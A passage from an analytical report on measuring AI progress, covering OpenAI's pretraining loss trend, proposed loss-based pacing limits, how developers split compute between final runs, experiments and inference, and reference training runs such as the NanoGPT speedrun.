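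OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small. Random error from a small sample should not produce a fall of 0.15, particularly because every model was tested on the same passages, so an unusually easy passage would improve all their results. But a small sample of one company's code could still be unrepresentative.

gw's account seems the best of these for the bend. It fits the public history of OpenAI's training runs, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which the flat years are the anomaly. It also makes a prediction. A company that is catching up will slow down once it has used its spare chips and its unused ideas. If the loss is still falling at 0.156 a year in late 2027, catching up will no longer be a good explanation.

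### Records that would separate the explanations

METR's post also discusses what additional data would help. Each of the explanations would leave a different trace in OpenAI's records:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Larger runs | Pretraining compute jumped in 2026, by about as much as the fall in loss implies |
| Stored-up human research | Efficiency jumped once, and the methods responsible date from 2024 and 2025 |
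| AI-assisted research | Efficiency kept improving faster after Spud, through methods found in 2026 with substantial help from AI |
| A fault in the measurement | The bend shrinks on other kinds of text, or when OpenAI counts loss per byte |

The most valuable addition to the chart would be each model's pretraining compute, followed by the date its training ended. OpenAI plotted its models by release or evaluation date, so a company that starts releasing models sooner after training gets a steeper line even if its models improve no faster. Reporting loss in bits per byte would solve the problem of models splitting text into different pieces, because a byte is the same for every model. Magic already reports its results this way.

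OpenAI could supply all of this except the third row of the table without describing any of its methods. To tell whether AI or people found an improvement, an investigator would have to look at how the research was done, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that even then the answer is a matter of judgement.

### What loss leaves out

The flat years in OpenAI's curve include 2024, when reasoning models arrived and progress on the ECI nearly doubled in speed. GPT-4o and o3 have similar loss, but their ECI scores are about 127 and 149. At the pace of recent reasoning models, that gap equals more than a year and a half of frontier progress. A monitor who watched only loss would have missed it.

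The omission follows from how developers measure loss. A base model has to predict the next piece of text immediately, whereas reasoning models gain most of their advantage by writing out intermediate steps. OpenAI says that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. According to Techkoll, Kaplan draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's experience, writing that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, measured partly by the ECI, but hardly changed the loss.

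Ivanov tried to put a number on what loss misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging in size from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted the equation

ECI score = c + u · (log-perplexity of the base model) + v · (release date)

The last coefficient, v, is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. The estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Models at fixed perplexity therefore improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models (35 to 75%).

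This regression has the same problem as Ho and colleagues' work, because loss and release date tend to be correlated. Ivanov is better placed because his models vary widely in size, so models from the same months have very different losses, and because his equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. But he used only 19 models, and he left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. Restricting the data to one developer changed the result more than his other checks did, though 52% stayed within the error bars in every check.

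Ivanov separates gains by stage of training, and both stages mix hardware and software improvements, so the 52% does not measure the contribution of algorithms. That share, the gain at fixed perplexity, includes better reinforcement learning, but also more compute spent on reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The rest of the gain, which comes with lower loss, combines larger pretraining runs with better pretraining methods.

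### Why the capability indices didn't bend

If loss measures something real about intelligence, a sudden improvement in 2026 should appear in benchmark results. METR checked the ECI and its own index, the MCI, and found no break in either at that time. On 5 December, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich published a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises.

The researchers suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts text, which loss measures, and in how effectively they use many pieces of output, for example to reason, check their work and try again. Both the ECI and the MCI let models write flexibly, so progress in the second ability can raise scores without a change in loss. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models. This explanation is a hypothesis from a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its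 reports and which doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's view.

The hypothesis is a good explanation for 2024, when scores rose quickly and loss hardly moved, but a weaker one for 2026. If loss began to fall quickly while the indices kept rising at their old pace, gains from the second ability must have slowed just as gains from the first picked up. OpenAI could have caused that by moving people and chips back to pretraining, but without evidence of such a move, the timing would have to be a coincidence.

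The indices may also have sped up without anyone being able to detect it yet. In Ivanov's data, falling loss accounts for about 6.4 of the 13.3 points that open models gained each year. If OpenAI's return to pretraining added the same amount to an ECI trend of 14 points a year, the new trend would be about 20 points a year, less than 1.5 times the old one. A monitor would probably need almost a year to detect a change of that size, and only nine months passed between the bend and OpenAI's disclosure. This calculation uses a coefficient from open models, and OpenAI's loss may have fallen faster than theirs.

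A regulator shouldn't treat "seven times faster" as a measure of AI progress as a whole, because it describes one company's base models on one kind of text, measured against an unusually flat baseline.

### Loss as a shared limit

Pachocki published the data to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

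For a regulator, a limit on loss has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because it applies to any base model of a given quality, however little compute its developer needed. One METR employee, speaking personally, argued on social media that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the current acceleration and that a limit on compute would not account for them.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. His objection about reinforcement learning is serious, because a limit on loss would still let a company improve its models through post-training, as OpenAI did for most of 2023 to 2025. Ivanov estimates that, if his results carry over to closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown could be smaller, since companies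 under a limit would have more reason to work on post-training.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think other proposals would work better. They suspect that existing base models may already be good enough for a company to reach a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. They also worry that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing one, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick. Detecting subtler ones, such as odd training data or a different training objective, would require auditors who can read the company's training code and try to recover the model's hidden ability through further training.

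Larsen and colleagues are less concerned that companies measure loss on different data, because they think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for everyone. A shared test set would also help with attribution by putting OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves on the same scale.

Their other concern is that a limit on loss wouldn't stop research. Companies would keep finding better methods without using them, and these methods could leak to a rival or allow a sudden jump if a company broke the agreement. Meanwhile, the published loss curve would stay flat at the limit and wouldn't show how much unused progress had built up.

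Compute records would show part of the algorithmic progress. At a fixed loss, effective compute is fixed too, so every improvement in pretraining methods that a company used would reduce the compute it needed to reach the loss limit. If one year's model took 10²⁷ FLOP and the next year's took 10²⁶ for the same loss, efficiency grew tenfold. The records would not show improvements that the company tested only in small experiments and held back from its large runs. To find those, a regulator would have to ask for the experiments' results or require the company to repeat a standard training run with its newest methods.

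## How developers split compute between training, experiments and inference

A company under a limit on pretraining loss could keep testing new methods in small experiments, which also need chips. At the three developers whose spending outsiders have broken down, these experiments and other research cost several times as much as the final training runs that produce finished models. Counting only the final runs therefore leaves out most of the hardware behind AI progress.

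### OpenAI's compute in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI spent its compute budget in 2024. It started from figures that OpenAI showed investors that September, which The Information and The New York Times reported. The figures listed training compute at $3 billion, inference for users at $1.8 billion, and research compute at $1 billion. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated the actual research spending at $2 billion. Since outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

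Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $400 million. GPT-4o's estimated 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $14 million to $70 million at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending.

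That share could be off by quite a lot without changing the conclusion. Taking the top of all three ranges for GPT-4.5 gives $1.2 billion, a quarter of R&D compute. Spreading the research cost over one year or three would put the final runs' share at about 13% or 8%, respectively. The investor figures included projections for the last quarter of 2024 and presumably left out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, but neither problem is likely to turn 10% into a majority.

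### Company accounts since then

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with their own estimates of what the companies' final training runs cost.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs' share |
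|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu wondered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Much of MiniMax's share also depends on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, though this is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes research on them.

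Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of the compute bill went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. The third-quarter bill was nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI).

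OpenAI's more recent totals are less detailed. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion for 2025. An earlier projection put 2025 R&D compute at $9 billion, which would be a little over half of the total, down from almost three quarters in 2024. The $9 billion and $17 billion figures come from different times, so the fall may not be real.

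Accounts like these are better evidence than leaked slides, but dollars are a poor unit for compute. A dollar bought far more operations in 2026 than in 2024, and the amount it buys also varies within one company. Forlini reports that Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, uses four makes of chip, and has started leasing whole data centres for $125.2 billion over five years. Splitting spending between R&D and customers also doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

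### What each kind of compute contributes

The compute used in the final training run is the physical compute in the growth identity, because the scaling law relates a model's quality to the operations used to train it. Researchers use experiments to learn which methods work, which raises the algorithmic efficiency of later models.

Inference can also improve later models, because developers use existing models to write training text and AI agents to write research code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers report how they allocate compute and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. In one week of July, AI-driven work used about 12% of the company's AI R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6%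 of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably larger, since R&D compute spending was on course to rise from $5 billion to $9 billion. A monitor who counted only final runs would have to credit better methods with all of the improvement. That would leave out the 1.8-fold growth in R&D compute spending, some of which went to the experiments that improved the methods.

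### The compute behind 36 innovations

How much hardware does it take to find a better method? Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the operations in all its experiments, and noted the combined speed of the chips. These are some of the results:

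| Innovation | Year | Operations, FLOP | Chip speed, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | No figure |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | No figure |

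Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of those nine rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers needed many chips to test them but no full training run. For the others, the number of operations grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). This was faster than chips got cheaper, so researchers were spending more.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various compute caps. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a cap of eight H100 chips would each have ruled out about half of them. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. However, the count covers past papers and does not simulate research under a cap, where researchers would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones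 sooner.

Barnett's full list, sorted by date, shows a strong trend that the ten-year average hides. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Date of innovation | Number in the list | Number under 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

On this evidence, a compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed nearly all of the early innovations but none of the latest. Barnett expects the median innovation to take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if trends continue, and says caps at those levels might then slow progress. But the table may exaggerate how much compute researchers need. Several of the 2024 innovations came from DeepSeek, which had large clusters and may have used them for tests that would have worked on smaller ones.

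Counting every innovation equally also obscures how much each one improved efficiency. In the MIT experiments, the Transformer accounted for 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023, and its inventors' experiments would have used a fiftieth of the compute allowed under the GPT-2 cap. The Chinchilla correction accounted for another 16%, but the experiments behind it would have used about 50 times the cap. Both improvements save more compute in larger runs, so a developer under a cap could have discovered the Transformer without getting most of its benefit.

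### Is experiment compute a bottleneck?

The experiments in Barnett's list total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating them would cost about $2 million at 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final training runs in 2024, about 2,000 times as much.

Part of the gap comes from what Barnett's sources leave out. Published papers rarely include failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often doesn't test it at large scale. The list also excludes post-training and anything the closed developers kept secret. Some of OpenAI's spending went to generating data and training models it never released. Someone who thinks compute is a bottleneck can argue that discovery requires this hidden work. A sceptic can reply that rich companies run many experiments they could do without, and that DeepSeek found important methods with much less hardware.

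Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case for a bottleneck using a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and R&D compute stays fixed, progress becomes 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. If the company also buys ten times the compute, progress becomes ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. On a logarithmic scale, AI then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. METR had attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and applying this split would reduce AI's share to about 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

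Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's accounts allow a rough check. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. If serving customers costs 18% of revenue, about the most that the first-half figures allow, Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on other compute in the first quarter and almost $7 billion in the third. That is a 2.8-fold rise in half a year, compared with 2-fold at the company's usual growth rate of 4× a year. R&D compute seems to have grown unusually fast in 2026, which supports Tadepalli's inference, but much of the increase came in the summer, too late to explain an acceleration that began in October 2025.

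The right division of credit also depends on what "credit" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, taking away the AI tools would also remove the reason for the chips, and METR's 80% is closer to the right answer. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a government considering a limit on experiment compute, which needs to know how much progress would slow if researchers kept their tools but lost the chips. By the formula, halving R&D compute would slow software progress by 27%.

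METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. That is compatible with Tadepalli's view, since a company that can buy more chips whenever it needs them won't run short, though a shortage would matter a great deal to a company that couldn't. Compute could also become more important as AI takes over more of the research. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI systems fully automate their own improvement and only compute limits the pace. Research labour would then be a form of compute too, because the agents run on chips.

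Chip limits can't stop algorithmic progress, because researchers have found some very valuable methods with little compute. But limits would probably slow progress at the frontier, where finding and testing new methods now takes much more compute than it used to. How much they would slow it depends on the exponent in the formula, and only the companies have the records needed to estimate that.

### Designing the report

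*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for reporting how companies split their compute. Each company would log the chip-hours, chip type, owner and purpose of every workload. About every two weeks, it would publish the shares of compute that went to customers, safeguards, capabilities research and other research, and the share that sat idle. An outside auditor would check the figures, and the company would describe a random sample of the projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities.

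They designed this to verify a slowdown in which companies move compute from capabilities research to customers. In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, and this single category covers final runs, experiments and the production of training data. Attribution requires separating these. The same logs could support a report with the following categories:

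| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | Pretraining and post-training of any model that the company releases or uses internally |
| Experiments | Runs that test methods or data, practice runs for a larger model, and abandoned runs |
| Data generation | Inference that produces or filters training data |
| Research agents | Inference by AI systems that help with the company's research |
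| Customers | Inference for users, including the safeguards that monitor it |
| Other | Safety research, evaluations, other internal use and idle chips |

The report should give both chip-hours, which measure the resources the company committed, and operations performed, which measure the computation it got from them. The two can differ widely because experiments, as Denain and Wu note, tend to waste more chip time than final runs on waiting, failed jobs and debugging. If final runs take 10% of chip-hours at 40% utilization and everything else in R&D runs at 20%, final runs account for 18% of the operations. Companies that use several kinds of chip also need a common unit. Dean and Larsen suggest converting everything to H100-equivalents and publishing the conversion ratios, so that nobody can create an apparent trend by changing them.

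Monthly figures, reported every quarter, would be frequent enough for attribution. Final training runs can last for months, and a two-week figure would jump whenever one began or ended. The company should also record the total compute used to train each model, regardless of when it was used. Denain and Wu had no such totals, so they had to assume that companies pay for a model about a quarter before releasing it.

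The hardest cases are those in which one workload could belong to two categories.

Dean and Larsen classify rollouts, a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, as internal inference. For attribution, rollouts should count as part of the training run they serve, because the finished model depends on them. The company should still list them on a separate line because they use chips inefficiently. The degree of inefficiency is unclear. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix.

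In distillation, the compute that the larger model uses to write training examples counts as data generation and also goes into the smaller model's account. The compute used to train the larger model stays in that model's account, and the smaller model's account refers to it, so that the total doesn't count it twice. If the larger model belongs to another company, the report should give the amount of text obtained. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and MiniMax's compute total wouldn't include the compute used to develop Claude. Answers to customers can also become training data, and Dean and Larsen would report the compute for these answers as a separate part of customer inference.

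If a final training run fails, the company reclassifies its compute as experiments and restates its earlier figures. If a later model starts from the failed run's parameters, the compute counts toward that model instead. Without such a rule, a company could make its training look more efficient by abandoning runs and starting again.

Rented chips count toward the total of the company whose workloads they run, whoever owns them. Otherwise the figures would depend on business models. For example, Z.ai's disclosed R&D compute includes fees to outside providers but not the hardware it owns. The compute that cloud companies use to sell a developer's models to their own customers needs a separate line because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes, the developer may not be able to move it to research. Spending would also be a misleading measure of this compute, because Anthropic pays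 for it and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, paid for none of it and booked 20% of the revenue.

When an internal agent starts an experiment, the agent's inference counts under research agents and the experiment counts under experiments. Dean and Larsen's logs would record which agent started which job, so a company could also report how much of its experiment compute agents had directed, a useful sign of automation. A single figure for "AI-driven" research can include the agents' inference, the experiments they start, or both.

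### When the total stays flat and experiments grow

Suppose a developer has the same chips for two years and reports these shares of its chip-hours:

| Category | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 20% | 10% |
| Experiments | 40% | 60% |
| Data generation and research agents | 10% | 10% |
| Customers | 25% | 15% |
| Other | 5% | 5% |

An observer who tracked chip purchases would see no change, although experiment compute grew by half. It may have grown because AI tools gave researchers more ideas worth testing, or because good ideas became harder to find and each improvement took more tests. The company may also have been preparing for a much larger training run the following year, or it may have abandoned a large run and reclassified it as an experiment.

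The experiments may not even have used more computation in the second year. If their utilization fell from 30% to 20%, the 60 units of chip time that year performed as many operations as the 40 units in the first. Reporting operations as well as chip-hours would show whether this happened. An abandoned run, or a practice run for a bigger one, could be identified from a list of the largest runs.

To separate the remaining explanations, a government would need to measure directly how much algorithmic efficiency improved. By Greenblatt's formula, 50% more experiment compute makes software progress 1.5^0.45, or 1.2, times as fast if nothing else changes. If efficiency grew 3× in the first year, it would then grow 3^1.2, or about 3.7×, in the second.

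| Measured efficiency gain in the second year | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| 3× | The additional experiments only made up for ideas becoming harder to find |
| 3.7× | The additional experiment compute is enough to explain the speedup |
| 9× | Researchers also became about 2.5 times as productive, perhaps with help from AI |

Benchmark scores could easily mislead here, because progress in released models would appear to slow in the year that algorithmic progress sped up. If the developer trains one model a year, the second model gets half as much compute as the first. Even with a 3.7× gain in efficiency, its effective compute is only 1.9 times the first model's, compared with 3 times under the old split and the old pace of research.

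A developer can't keep speeding up software progress by moving chips to experiments. Experiments already take 60% of its chips, so using every chip for them would increase experiment compute by only another two thirds. By the same formula, that would make software progress 26% faster. Any further speedup would have to come from more chips, better use of the chips it has, or more productive researchers.

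## A standard training run as a measure of algorithmic efficiency

A developer can measure its algorithmic efficiency directly by repeating a reference training run at set intervals. Each time, it trains a model with its current best methods under the same rules. The rules can fix the amount of compute, in which case the developer reports the model's score on a fixed test, or they can fix the score, in which case it reports how little compute it needed to reach that score.

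The second version is easier to interpret because it doesn't require knowing the scaling exponent b. Under the first version, suppose a developer's loss at a fixed budget falls by 3% in six months. By the simple scaling law, that is an efficiency gain of 1.8× if b is 0.05 but only 1.4× if b is 0.1. Under the second version, suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls from 10²¹ FLOP in January to 4 × 10²⁰ in July. The developer's methods became 2.5 times as efficient in six months, or 6.25× a year if the pace continues.

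### Proposals that come close

Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this as a reporting duty. The nearest proposal is in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which lists 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and with what effects. The fifth is the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. Companies could report it individually or as an industry-wide figure, ideally for both training and inference. The paper notes that an accurate figure could require companies to train extra models that they won't use in production, which would amount to a reference training run. However, the measure isn't among the four that the paper picks out for confidential reporting to governments.

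Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, want companies to publish how fast their models are improving. Companies would break this progress down, in units of effective compute, into pretraining, post-training, algorithms, data and other sources. The report, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, advises against making this a legal requirement and doesn't specify how companies should measure the progress. Davidson's proposal to test new methods at the previous year's budget is more specific and would amount to one reference run a year.

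### Matching AlexNet

The method is older than these proposals. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, used AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet picture collection as a fixed target. To meet it, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They trained public versions of later designs until each reached the target. They then calculated the total operations each design needed by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through the collection. By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass.

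On a harder ImageNet target, efficiency improved at almost the same pace, doubling every 17 months. Other tasks gave different rates. In translation, the Transformer matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. A government that relied on one test could therefore get a rate that applies to few other tasks.

The measured efficiency also depended on small details of training. At first, many models reached the target on exactly the 31st pass, when the standard settings cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) tenfold. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, which equals 16 to 32 months of progress if efficiency doubles every 16 months.

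Hernandez and Brown counted operations because training costs change for several reasons. Entrants in the DawnBench contest cut the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Better methods, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips all contributed to that 184-fold fall. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* reported at the time that OpenAI hoped public measurements of efficiency would inform policy.

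### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a reference run for language models. Contestants train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 chips until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls to 3.28. The fastest time wins, and the code for every record is public. The contest started from code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes.

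| Date | Record | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31× |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33× |
| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400× |

The last step came from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), which gave the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short sequences of text. That change improved the record more than everything else since the start of 2025.

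Two analyses of the contest, both made before that change, break down the roughly 31-fold speedup achieved by early 2026. METR (2026) used Claude to help classify all 77 records by how hard each idea was to find and where it came from. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI models to estimate how many operations each record took.

| Question | Analysis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
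| How hard was the idea to find? | METR | Shallow or moderate 21×, deep or breakthrough 1.5× |
| Where did it come from? | METR | Imported 6.7×, adapted 3.0×, invented for the contest 1.6× |
| What did it save? | Gundlach | Fewer operations 28×, faster operations 1.1× |

The factors in each row multiply to about 31. Gundlach also sorted the records by type of innovation and found that changes to the model's architecture contributed most. This result is rougher because he had Claude pick one category per record, though many records combine several changes.

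The last row shows only small gains from faster operations, which makes the contest more useful for measuring algorithmic efficiency, because those gains count as utilization. They were small partly because Karpathy's code already used the chips well. Even so, measuring in seconds is a problem because the time can change when the training method doesn't. Brunborg's list of records includes one that contestants set by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the standard software for training, which saved 2.4%. Another record rose from 176 to 180.8 seconds when the organisers changed the timing and the software, although the method was the same.

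Algorithmic progress was also slower than the contest's 31-fold gain in 22 months, or 6.5× a year, suggests, because most of the early records applied research that other people had already published. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out and gets 1.6× a year. The contest fixes the training data, and he estimates that better data would raise the total gain to about 300-fold, or 2.2× a year. Karpathy, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), says the cost of training a full-size GPT-2 fell 600-fold over the same seven years, from about $43,000 to $73. Gundlach estimates that chips became roughly ten times cheaper per operation, which leaves about 60-fold, or 1.8× a year, for everything else.

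If a regulator had started such a series with outdated methods, it would have mistaken catching up to existing methods for rapid software progress. The first reference run has to use the developer's best methods, or later results will exaggerate the developer's progress.

### What the speedrun says about AI researchers

METR studied the contest because it offers human results on a real research problem to compare with those of AI agents. By April 2026, four records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but recent human records looked much the same, so it drew no conclusion about whether agents' ideas are shallower. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

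A list of records leaves out the failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that the student team that set the May record saved 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments. METR did not know how many attempts the four AI-assisted records took, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them. In July, METR (2026) repeated that it was hard to weigh such contributions against human effort.

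The AI company Prime Intellect supplied some of the missing numbers, using a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and a few related settings. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. In the company's later comparison of 18 models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days and closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and a newer human record.

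AI agents' training data may include earlier records or the research behind them. METR suggests starting the agents from a chosen point in the contest's history and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point. A government could do this with a private reference task to learn how much AI can contribute on its own, which a company's overall efficiency gain doesn't show.

### A ladder of training runs

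Small training runs are cheap. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what an H100 achieves at 40% utilization, takes 694 hours to perform 10²¹ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $1,400, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Four runs from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, each ten times larger than the last, would cost $1.5 million. Repeating every run three times to measure random variation would bring the total to $4.6 million, less than 0.05% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Tuning the methods for each size would raise the total further, perhaps several times over.

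The ladder could reveal scale dependence. In this invented example, a company compares this year's methods with last year's:

| Last year's compute, FLOP | Compute now needed for the same loss, FLOP | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.0× |
| 10²² | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 2.5× |
| 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²² | 3.1× |
| 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²³ | 3.9× |

The smallest run alone would give a gain of 2×. Across all four runs, the gain grows by 25% with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, the gain would be 7.6× at 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs in 2026.

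The company should also keep last year's code and run it again alongside the new methods. If the old code doesn't give the same result as before, something other than the methods has changed, as happened when the speedrun's organisers changed the timing.

Reference runs could detect a software-led acceleration much sooner than public benchmark scores. Suppose efficiency normally grows 3× a year, or 1.7× in six months, and the runs measure it to within 10%. If the pace doubled, the next six-month report would show 3× growth. If the pace rose by 20%, the report would show 1.9×, which is too close to 1.7× to confirm an acceleration from one report.

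Progress can be uneven even when it is measured precisely. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling by 20%. A company could have a good idea just before or just after any half-yearly measurement, so a regulator would need several reports to recognise a modest change in pace.

### Would the small runs predict the large ones?

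Small runs can understate how much a method helps at the frontier. By the MIT team's formula, the Chinchilla correction would have looked far less useful on the ladder's smallest run than on its largest.

Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its innovations probably won't work in larger models. Gundlach found slightly larger gains in small models than in bigger ones, and suspects that some of the innovations work only at one size. Others do carry over to larger models. For example, contestants invented the Muon optimizer for the speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open models, later adopted it.

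A ladder catches both kinds of error within its own range, but its top rung is still a thousand times smaller than the largest runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, too much to repeat for measurement alone. The company could use its latest frontier model as a free extra rung, since it already knows how much compute the model used and can easily measure its loss on the same text. It would still have to extrapolate to estimate what last year's methods would have achieved at that size. If a method helped only above 10²⁴ FLOP, the frontier model would do better than the ladder predicts, but the comparison would not show why.

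### Adding post-training

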